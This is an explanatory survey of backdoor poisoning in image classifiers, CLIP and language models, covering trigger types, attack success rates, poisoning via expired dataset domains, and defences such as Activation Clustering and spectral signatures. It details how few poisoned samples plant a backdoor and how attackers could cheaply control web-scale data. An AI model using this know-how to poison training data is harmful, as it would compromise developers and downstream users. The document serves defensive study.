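# Defences against backdoors in deep networks: Activation Clustering, data cleaning and CleanCLIP

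## Backdoors, poisoned training data and contrastive image–text models

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a deep neural network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves like any other. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor because a test set won't contain the trigger unless the tester already knows what it looks like. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the earliest demonstrations to 2017. In one, researchers poisoned a tenth of a training set of handwritten digits. The network trained on it gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of digits with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.17%.

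### A patch that means "banana"

Most attackers in this literature work through the training data. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label other objects as bananas. The attacker pastes the same small square of noise onto photographs of dogs, cars and churches, changes every label to "banana" and adds the altered images to the training data. Each altered image is a poisoned example, the square is the trigger, and "banana" is the target label. The altered images have nothing in common except the square, so the easiest way for the network to fit their labels is to learn to associate the square with "banana". The trained network then classifies a photograph of a fire engine as a banana if the square is on it, and as a fire engine otherwise.

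Two numbers describe how well the attack has worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images, taken from every class except the target, that the model assigns to the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{\text{triggered non-banana images classified as banana}\}}{\#\{\text{triggered non-banana images}\}}$$

The ASR excludes images of real bananas because the model would classify them as bananas anyway. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants an ASR near 100% and a clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model, so that nobody notices the attack. A defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. Lowering the ASR alone is easy, since a network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has an ASR of about 0.1%.

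The poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, can be measured over the whole training set or over a single class, and Guo and colleagues define both. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned images labelled "banana" to a training set of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, the poison rate is 0.01% over the whole set but 9% over the banana class. For a defender who examines one class at a time, the relevant rate is 9%. Captions do not sort images into classes, so the rate over the whole set is the natural one for image–text data.

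### Four kinds of poisoning

Tests of defences for image–text models repeatedly use the same four kinds of poisoning. The settings below for each kind come from *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the defence of that name and used "banana" as the target label throughout.

BadNet, the patch in the running example, is a visible square of 16 by 16 pixels that covers about half a percent of a typical 224-by-224 input.

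The Blended attack spreads the trigger over the whole image. Each poisoned image is a weighted sum, $x' = 0.8x + 0.2n$, where $x$ is the original and $n$ is an image of random noise. The result looks like a slightly grainy photograph.

WaNet bends the image with the same small, smooth distortion every time, rather than adding anything to it. It relies on people being bad at noticing smooth geometric changes.

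In these three kinds of attack, the attacker also replaces the caption with one for the target, such as "a photo of a banana". The poisoning can then be detected because the caption no longer fits the picture. Label-consistent poisoning avoids this mismatch by adding the square patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas and leaving those captions unchanged.

Bansal and colleagues tested all four on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. For each test, they trained it on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of about three million captioned web images, and poisoned 1,500 of the image–caption pairs (0.05%).

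| Poisoning | Change to the image | Caption | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | visible patch | replaced | 99.94% | 19.06% |
| Blended | faint overlay of noise | replaced | 99.45% | 18.33% |
| WaNet | smooth warp | replaced | 99.17% | 18.83% |
| Label-consistent | visible patch | unchanged | 83.58% | 19.33% |

These models had a clean accuracy of only 19%, but they had to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, without training on its labels. They had also seen less than 1% as many image–text pairs as OpenAI's original CLIP.

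The near-perfect success rates may not apply to other networks, because all four come from models that use a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to read images. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of triggers on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the more recent design. WaNet at a poison rate of 0.1% reached an ASR of 83.8% on the ResNet and 12.2% on the transformer. Label-consistent poisoning at 0.07% reached 95.0% and 19.0%. The plain patch worked on both, though the transformer's figure of 99.8% came at a poison rate ten times higher than the ResNet's. A defence that reduces WaNet's ASR to 10% is therefore a large improvement on the ResNet but changes little on the transformer.

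### Who attacks, and where a defender can act

The discussion so far assumes an attacker who can alter some of the training data and nothing else. Someone else collects the rest, chooses the training procedure and runs it. Guo and colleagues call this partial control.

An attacker with full control trains the model and then publishes or sells it. They can poison as much data as they like and change the training objective to suit the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues tested a mild version of this attack by training OpenAI's released CLIP further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of which carried the BadNet patch. The ASR was 94.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. Someone who downloaded this model from a model-sharing site would have little reason to suspect it and no training data to inspect.

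The defender's options depend on which attacker they face. Whoever trains the model can examine the training data and throw out what looks poisoned; several defences of this sort search for clusters of poisoned examples inside the network. A defender can also act on the finished model, either to decide whether it contains a backdoor or to weaken the backdoor by further training on clean data. Or the defender can screen each input as it arrives and refuse those that seem to carry a trigger. A user who has downloaded somebody else's model has only the model and the inputs to work with. (Guo and colleagues use "data level" for the screening of inputs and "training dataset level" for the cleaning of training data, which is easy to misread.)

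An input filter has to be fast because it runs every time anyone uses the model. Cleaning the training data happens only once, but at low poison rates even a fairly accurate detector can discard far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. With 300 poisoned pairs among three million, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean pairs discards about 30,000 of them to catch at most 300. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the loss harms the model, and web data contains so much rubbish that the harm can be very small.

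### Representations and the CLIP objective

A deep network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The list at a given layer, usually one near the end, is the network's representation of the image. It defines a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where images that the network processes similarly lie close together.

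An ordinary classifier has a final layer on top of the representation, with one output per class. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) has no fixed classes. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors called embeddings in the same space. CLIP scales each embedding to length 1, so the inner product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

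Training runs on batches of $N$ image–caption pairs. Write $I_j$ for the embedding of the $j$-th image and $T_k$ for that of the $k$-th caption. The multimodal contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

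In the first sum, the fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to an image's correct caption among the $N$ captions in the batch. The second sum does the same for each caption, with the images as the candidates. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

A batch of two pairs is enough to see it work. Let each image have similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, and let $\tau = 0.1$. Dividing by the temperature gives 3 and 1. The probability of the right match is

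$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} = \frac{20.09}{20.09+2.72} \approx 0.88,$$

and $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.127$. All four terms (two images, two captions) are equal, so the loss of the batch is 0.127 as well. Training can reduce it further by drawing matched pairs together or pushing mismatched ones apart.

Now suppose one of the two pairs is poisoned and matches a picture of a dog with the square on it to the caption "a photo of a banana". Early in training, the picture is equally similar to both captions, say 0.1 to each. The probability of the "right" match is then 0.5, and this image's loss term is 0.693, more than five times what it was for the clean pair. Training treats the poisoned pair like any other and changes the encoders until picture and caption agree. Across many poisoned pairs, the dogs and churches differ but the square stays the same, so the simplest change is to move the embedding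 of any image with the square towards those of the banana captions.

The model can also reduce the same loss by moving the caption's embedding instead of the picture's. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first study of such attacks on models of this kind, that this makes the attacker's job less direct than with an ordinary classifier. But when the poisoned images come with many different captions about the target, moving the images' embeddings is simpler for the model than moving every caption's.

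CLIP can classify a picture given only the names of the classes. The user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a tench", "a photo of a banana"), and CLIP embeds the captions and the picture, then picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples from the task, and the 19% and 59.6% above are zero-shot accuracies. A backdoor directly affects zero-shot classification, since the model embeds a picture with the trigger near the banana caption whatever else the picture shows. Carlini and Terzis found that the embeddings of two ordinary images typically had a similarity near 0.1 in their model, while those of two images with the trigger averaged 0.78, about five standard deviations higher than expected.

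Developers often reuse the image encoder in other systems by training a small classifier on its embeddings. The backdoor may not always survive this step. Carlini and Terzis found that the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the added classifier was not, and they could not explain why. Bansal and colleagues used a higher poison rate than most of the earlier tests and measured an attack success rate of 89.81% through such a classifier.

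### Why web-collected pairs are exposed

CLIP is appealing because it learns from captions people have already written, so nobody has to label anything. This also means that nobody looks at the data, and hundreds of millions of image–text pairs are too many for people to check.

The way these datasets are distributed makes them easier to poison. Storage costs and copyright keep most publishers from distributing the images themselves, so they release a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Whoever controls an address at the time of the download decides which image the user gets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that many of these addresses were for sale because their domain registrations had lapsed. About 1% of the images in CC3M, and 0.71% of those in LAION-400M, a set of some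 400 million pairs, were on expired domains. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M. Both datasets were still in use. The team bought a few of the domains, logged the requests, and counted at least 29 downloads of CC3M and 10 of LAION-400M a month.

A buyer of domains controls the pictures but not the captions, which the index fixes, so the attacker can only use addresses whose captions already mention the target. To test whether this restriction defeats the attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the set, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. This test used no trigger and targeted one specific picture, which takes far fewer poisoned examples than a backdoor that works on any picture. The claim that a buyer of domains could plant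 a backdoor is an inference from two separate facts. An attacker can afford to control 0.01% of the data, and other experiments have planted backdoors by poisoning that fraction. The inference seems sound, but Carlini and colleagues did not run the whole backdoor attack from end to end.

The researchers also found no one who had carried out the attack. They searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. The one match among CC3M's larger domains belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement, and LAION-400M yielded none. After the researchers notified the maintainers, those of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a user check that a downloaded image is identical to the original. The check also rejects images that have only been resized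 or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million original CC3M images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, presumably because most of the others had been altered in these ways. A matching hash shows only that the picture has not changed since the maintainer indexed it, so the check cannot detect a trigger that was there from the start.

A backdoor can arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues ranked the images of CC3M by how isolated their representations were, and near the top they found 798 nearly identical pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03% of the data, well within the range that works for deliberate poisoning. They then used an optimisation method to recover a trigger from their own CLIP model and from a public one that the OpenCLIP project had trained on a larger sister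 dataset. Both times the recovered pattern was the birthday cake, and pasting it onto ImageNet pictures gave ASRs of 92.38% and 98.92%. These percentages are somewhat weaker evidence of a backdoor than they appear, because an optimised patch can also fool networks that have none. The recovery of the same cake from both models is harder to explain that way.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

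Carlini and Terzis gave the first figures for CLIP. Three poisoned pairs in three million were enough to make the model misclassify one chosen image in 40% of attempts. A backdoor attack with 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%) had an ASR of about 50%. Huang and colleagues contrast such low poisoning rates with the 1% to 10% that attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need. This is a fair rule of thumb, but the overview by Guo and colleagues includes a 2017 attack on a face-recognition network that exceeded 90% ASR at a poisoning rate of roughly 0.01%.

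Later groups got more out of the same number of poisoned pairs, or fewer.

| Study | Poisoned pairs or rate (CC3M) | ASR, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 (0.01%) | about 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75 (0.0025%) | 95.26% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 (0.01%) | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 (0.05%) | 99.94% |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.01% | 100.0% |

The row for 75 pairs is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Terzis's finding that 75 randomly placed patches had almost no effect on the embeddings, because Bansal and colleagues also placed the patch at random in each image. The two teams used different patches and captions, and Bansal and colleagues trained for about twice as many passes over the data. Any of these might explain the difference in results, but neither paper settles the question. It is safer for a defender to assume that 75 randomly placed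 patches can be enough to implant a backdoor.

The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 while varying the size of the dataset from 50,000 pairs to three million, and the strength of the backdoor barely changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, its strength held steady until the dataset reached about a million pairs, then declined. This suggests that there is a threshold beyond which the model has seen the trigger often enough that extra clean data does not dilute it. They also found that larger networks were easier to backdoor.

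The best evidence on this point since then comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

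*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) examined CLIP backdoors with triggers in the text instead of the image, using YFCC, a noisy set of web photographs. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target appeared among the top few search results. Single-word triggers passed 80% success with 75 poisoned samples, and whole-sentence triggers did so with 250. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, much as one would expect if there were a threshold.

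If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset, the poison rate an attacker needs falls as datasets grow. A defence tuned to find 1% or even 0.01% of the data would then be set for too large a group. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, 300 poisoned pairs would be less than 0.0001%. Applying the result to CLIP at that scale is an extrapolation, since Carlini and Terzis's fixed-count experiment used at most three million pairs.

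## Latent separability: Activation Clustering and its premises

Activation Clustering is a method for finding poisoned examples in a classifier's training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) as a defence against an attacker who controls only part of the training data and its labels, such as a dishonest crowdworker or someone who has compromised one of the data sources.

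### The argument

A backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons. The classifier in the banana example correctly labels a photograph of a banana because it has learned what bananas look like, but it also labels a fire engine "banana" because of the square on it. Chen and colleagues therefore expected the representations of the two kinds of image to form separate groups in the last hidden layer. The rest of the method depends on this premise, called latent separability.

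They also gave a reason to believe it. A poisoned image of a fire engine still looks like a fire engine, and a successful backdoor leaves the network able to distinguish ordinary fire engines from ordinary bananas. The network therefore has to represent the two classes differently, and the poisoned image should end up closer to the other fire engines than to the bananas. Variation among real bananas should matter less, because nothing in training requires the network to distinguish green ones from ripe ones.

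This reasoning applies only to poisoned examples that come from another class. In label-consistent poisoning, the poisoned images are also photographs of bananas, so they differ from the clean images only by the square. Chen and colleagues did not test that case. The reasoning also depends on a trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, searched for insecure code planted in training data without a trigger and found that Activation Clustering failed to isolate it.

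Activation Clustering also assumes that the poisoned examples are a minority of their class. Two of the three tests described below identify the poisoned group by its size. Guo and colleagues add that defences of this kind commonly assume that some classes contain no poison. Activation Clustering doesn't strictly need this assumption, since Chen and colleagues poisoned all ten classes in their main experiment.

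The defender must have the whole training set and be able to train a network on it. The data must also have class labels, which captions do not provide. The defender does not need any trusted clean data, and Chen and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to find backdoor poisoning without it. They contrast it with earlier defences that required 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with only 60,000 training images.

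### From training data to two clusters

The procedure has five steps before any decision about poison:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these representations by class.
4. Within each class, reduce each representation to ten numbers.
5. Split each class into two clusters.

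Training on the suspect data is deliberate, because the network has to learn the backdoor before its representations can reveal it. (The pseudocode sorts the examples by the class that the network predicts, while the text of the paper sorts them by label. The two mostly coincide once a network has fitted its training data.)

Chen and colleagues first used more of the network's layers on MNIST, but detection improved when they kept only the last hidden layer. They suggest that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which have little to do with whether an image is poisoned and mostly add noise.

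Step 4 reduces the number of dimensions because clustering depends on distances, which become less informative as dimensions are added and the nearest and farthest points end up almost equally far away. The reduction uses independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. ICA worked better than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance. Using six or fourteen components gave roughly the same results as using ten.

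For the split, Chen and colleagues use 2-means, the two-cluster version of the k-means algorithm. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. In this way it looks for the clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$, with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that minimise

$$\sum_{a \in C_1}\lVert a-\mu_1\rVert^2+\sum_{a \in C_2}\lVert a-\mu_2\rVert^2.$$

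The algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the data contain two groups. Given the whole numbers from 1 to 10, it separates 1–5 from 6–10, although there is no gap between 5 and 6. A split alone is therefore not evidence of poisoning, so the defender needs a further test.

### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Exclusionary reclassification requires the most computation of the tests. The defender trains a second network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the cluster's examples. If the cluster is clean, the second network should assign most of them to their labelled class. If the cluster is poisoned, the second network has not learned the trigger and should classify the images by what they show. Let $l$ be the number of examples it assigns to their own label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The score is $l/p$, and the defender treats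 the cluster as poisoned if this falls below a threshold, 1 by default.

Suppose a defender removes 150 images labelled "speed limit". The second network classifies 135 of them as stop signs, 2 as speed limits and the remaining 13 as other signs. The score is $2/135 \approx 0.015$, so the cluster counts as poisoned. The defender can also infer that the attacker probably started from pictures of stop signs.

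The score is less reliable when the poison comes from many classes. Suppose the attacker of the banana classifier drew 150 images from 150 different classes. If the second network classifies 148 of them correctly and the other two as bananas, then $l = 2$, $p = 1$ and the score is 2, so the cluster passes as clean. Comparing $l$ with all 148 images assigned to other classes would avoid this. Chen and colleagues never drew poison for one target from more than three classes, so the problem did not come up in their experiments. The test also requires the removed cluster to contain nearly all the poison, since the second network could learn the same backdoor from any poison left in the training data.

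Comparing cluster sizes takes much less computation because it doesn't require a second network. If 15% of a class is poisoned and 2-means separates the poison, the clusters will contain about 15% and 85% of the class. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tend to split more evenly. A defender who is confident that an attacker could not have poisoned more than, for example, 20% of a class can therefore treat any cluster below that size as poisoned. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the IBM library through which Chen and colleagues released their code, also offers a cruder rule in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module, which treats the smaller cluster as poisoned whatever its size. On a clean class, this rule could discard almost half the data.

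The third test asks whether two clusters describe the class well, using a general measure called the silhouette score. For each example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

and the score of the class is the average of $s_i$ over all its examples. An example at an average distance of 2 from its own cluster and 8 from the other has $s_i = 0.75$. If the distances are 4.5 and 5, $s_i$ is only 0.1, and a negative value means that the example is closer to the wrong cluster. A high average suggests that the class really does contain two groups, in which case the defender treats the smaller one as poisoned. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, though ideally the defender would set it by measuring the score on trusted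 clean data. That would bring back the very requirement that the method was meant to remove.

### Digits, road signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On MNIST, they inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each poisoned image and labelled the digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. For road signs, they used cropped images from LISA, a set of annotated video frames filmed from a moving car. The trigger was a picture of a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, and they labelled the poisoned images "speed limit". The third dataset was film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They added a nonsense signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

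On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, Activation Clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the training images into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way was only 58.6% accurate, whereas labelling every image clean would be about 90% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, was 99.96% for Activation Clustering and 15.8% for the raw pixels. When 33% of each class was poisoned, clustering the pixels was 90.8% accurate, presumably because a large group of nines among the images labelled zero can be detected without a neural network.

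On the road signs, the method found every poisoned image without a false alarm at poison rates of 15% and 33%. Chen and colleagues could not test lower rates on LISA because poisoning 10% or less of the target class failed to plant a backdoor. The method also made no errors on the film reviews, where about 9% of the negative class was poisoned. None of these tests used a class with much less than a tenth of its examples poisoned. A smaller poisoned group has less effect on where 2-means places its centres, so the algorithm might split the class along some natural division instead.

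Chen and colleagues did test whether natural divisions could mislead the method at higher rates. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The algorithm separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy, although it could have split the 7s from the 8s and 9s, or one kind of poison from another. It also made no mistakes on the LISA warning signs, a class that includes signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, when the poison came from both stop signs and speed limit signs.

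A plot of the 7+ representations fits Chen and colleagues' explanation for latent separability. The poisoned images lie together near the clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s are much less distinct from one another, probably because all three shared a label and training did not require the network to distinguish them.

### Where the tests disagree

Even with the right clusters, the defender must work out which classes are poisoned. Chen and colleagues compared the three tests on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Each cell below gives the figure for the poisoned version first.

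| Class | Size of smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| MNIST 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
| MNIST 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| MNIST 3 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 6.49 |
| MNIST 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| MNIST 5 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0 / 9.4 |
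| MNIST 7+ | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| LISA speed limit | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| LISA warning | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Film reviews, negative | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Only exclusionary reclassification gets all twenty cases right, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend it. But its margin is smaller than the scores suggest. The second network recognised just 57% of the removed clean 5s and 62% of the removed clean 7+ images as their own class. Removing a whole cluster may leave the second network with too few examples of a particular style of handwriting. Some of the scores disagree with the percentages published beside them. For the clean warning signs, the second network assigned 100% of the removed images to their own label, which would give a score far above the published 5.83. The percentages and the scores still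 give the same verdict in every case.

The clean versions of MNIST 4 and 7+ split 30/70 and the poisoned warning signs split 29/71, so the size test has almost no margin for separating them. A 20% limit misses the warning signs, while a 35% limit catches them but also flags the two clean classes. The smaller cluster in 7+ is about the size expected if 2-means had separated one of the three digits from the other two, but Chen and colleagues do not report what it contained.

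The silhouette score is even weaker. The poisoned warning signs score 0.09, the same as the clean ones, although Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes scored consistently higher than their clean versions. With a threshold of 0.12, the test misses the poisoned warning signs and MNIST 2. Raising the threshold to 0.15 also misses the speed limits, while lowering it to 0.10 wrongly flags the three clean classes that score 0.11.

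It may seem odd that the silhouette test fails on the warning signs when 2-means had separated the poison there without a single error. A rough calculation suggests that the reduction to ten components is partly responsible. ICA normally rescales all its components to a variance of 1. Suppose one component separates poisoned from clean examples perfectly and the other nine have nothing to do with the poison. Two examples from the same group then have an average squared distance of $2 \times 9 = 18$. If a fraction $r$ of the class is poisoned, the separating component adds $1/(r(1-r))$ to the squared distance between examples from different groups. At $r = 0.15$ this gives

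$$a \approx \sqrt{18} \approx 4.24, \qquad b \approx \sqrt{18+7.84} \approx 5.08, \qquad s \approx \frac{5.08-4.24}{5.08} \approx 0.17.$$

At $r = 0.30$, the rate for the warning signs, the same calculation gives about 0.11. Even perfect separation can therefore produce a low score, and the score falls as the poison rate approaches one half. The real representations are surely less tidy than the calculation assumes, but the estimates are close to the measured scores for most of the classes.

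Combining the size and silhouette tests doesn't solve the problem. In trojanvision, another library that includes the method, *training_filtering* by default looks for clusters smaller than 35% only in classes with a silhouette score above 0.1. On the figures above, these settings would discard 30% of the clean 7+ class and keep all the poison in the warning-sign class.

### When the poison is no longer a minority

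The method's results can depend heavily on the size limit, as a recent experiment shows. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, using a small white square as the trigger. Tamang used PCA instead of ICA and flagged a class's smaller cluster if it contained at most 35% of the class.

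If the target class originally makes up a fraction $q$ of the data and the attacker moves a further fraction $p$ into it, the poison rate within the class is $p/(q+p)$. For CIFAR-10, $q = 0.1$.

| Poison rate, whole set | Poison rate, target class | ASR | Poisoned images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% |

At the highest poisoning rate, the method flagged no images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked almost every time. This was probably because both clusters were larger than 35%, so the size limit prevented an alarm, but Tamang did not check whether 2-means had separated the poison correctly before the limit was applied. With the same limit, the method found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run on a set of chest X-rays, without a false alarm. The poison there made up 28% of the target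 class.

At 1%, the method missed about 42 of the 500 poisoned images, and Tamang did not retrain the network to test whether these were enough to plant the backdoor again.

Tamang also ran the method on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Three of the five runs produced no false alarms, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang could not explain why the results varied. If all the flagged images in each run came from one class of 5,000, that class was split about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other, much like the uneven clean classes that Chen and colleagues had found on MNIST. A defender who relied on cluster size alone would discard these clean images, whereas exclusionary reclassification might well have cleared them.

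### Inspecting and repairing

Chen and colleagues suggest that a person inspect a suspect cluster before deleting it. For images, they arrange thumbnails in a mosaic or average the images into one. The mosaic of poisoned images labelled as speed limits shows stop signs with sticky notes, so the poisoning is easy to recognise. For text, they extract each cluster's most typical words. One of the two clusters of negative reviews contained 479 of the 5,277 reviews, and its typical words were the attacker's signature along with "good" and "fun". This check works because the trigger is conspicuous and the labels are wrong. It would be less helpful against a faint trigger on correctly labelled images.

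Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, they can delete them and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster repair, giving the poisoned examples their correct labels and continuing to train the backdoored network on those examples alone. Because the images still carry the trigger, the network learns that a 3 with inverted pixels in the corner is still a 3. Exclusionary reclassification supplies the correct label if the poison comes from a single class.

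On MNIST, this repair took 14 epochs (passes over the training examples), compared with 80 for training from scratch. Each repair epoch was also shorter because it covered only the poisoned images. For a network trained with a poison rate of 33%, the repair reduced the error on a mixture of clean and triggered test images from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to 0–1.6%. Chen and colleagues report this repair only for MNIST, where they had identified nearly all the poison.

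### Could an attacker get round it?

Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones in the last hidden layer. They thought this would be difficult because the attacker controls neither the network's design nor its training, so the resemblance would have to hold whatever the defender chooses. An attacker could adjust each poisoned image to imitate the target class, but the network might then memorise those images rather than learn a trigger that works on new ones. Adjusting every input at test time instead would defeat the purpose of a backdoor, which is that anybody can activate it with something as simple as a sticky note.

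They concluded that there was "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" under the same assumptions about the attacker, but added that the question needed further work. Their argument is about how hard it would be to disguise the poison deliberately. It doesn't show that poison will separate when nobody has tried to disguise it, and Guo and colleagues report that poison often fails to separate when the trigger is subtle.

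Activation Clustering is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for networks that several parties train together, combines it with a second detector based on representations and treats an example as suspicious if either one flags it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also still includes it, but the documentation now warns users about the defence's limitations and links to a paper on them.

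## Outlying directions: spectral signatures and robust statistics

A poisoned group may be too small to get its own cluster, but if its images all lie far from the centre of the class on the same side, they make the class's representations vary more in that direction. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed looking for that direction instead of a second cluster.

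### Scoring examples along one direction

As in Activation Clustering, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data and records the representations from a late layer. The defender then takes each class in turn:

1. Subtract the average representation of the class from every representation in it.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred representations vary most. It is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred representations as its rows.
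3. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, $\tau_i = \langle R(x_i)-\bar{R},\, v\rangle^2$, where $R(x_i)$ is its representation and $\bar{R}$ is the class average.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

Finally, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. The defender doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose, but most of the removed examples are clean. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, the defender discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, about 15% of the training set, to catch at most 500 poisoned ones. In Tran and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy after retraining stayed close to the 92.67% of a network trained on unpoisoned data.

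Tran and colleagues expected poisoned images to stand out because the trigger alone is enough to predict the target label, so training strengthens the part of the representation that responds to it. Chen and colleagues had instead reasoned that a poisoned fire engine still resembles other fire engines. The newer explanation doesn't require the poisoned images to come from another class, so it could also cover label-consistent poisoning. The calculation needs a trained network's representations. On raw pixels, it failed to find the poison even when the trigger stayed in a fixed place.

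### How far away the poison has to be

Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned. Along some axis, the clean and the poisoned examples each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the centres of the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The variance of the whole class along that axis is then

$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

In an example dataset of 95 clean points and 5 poisoned ones, each group has variance 1, and the poisoned points lie 10 units from the clean ones along one axis. The variance of the whole dataset along that axis is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 5.75$. If every other axis has variance 1, this axis is the top direction. After centring, the clean points lie around −0.5 and the poisoned points around 9.5. Their average scores are about 1.25 and 91.25, so the poisoned points are easy to pick out.

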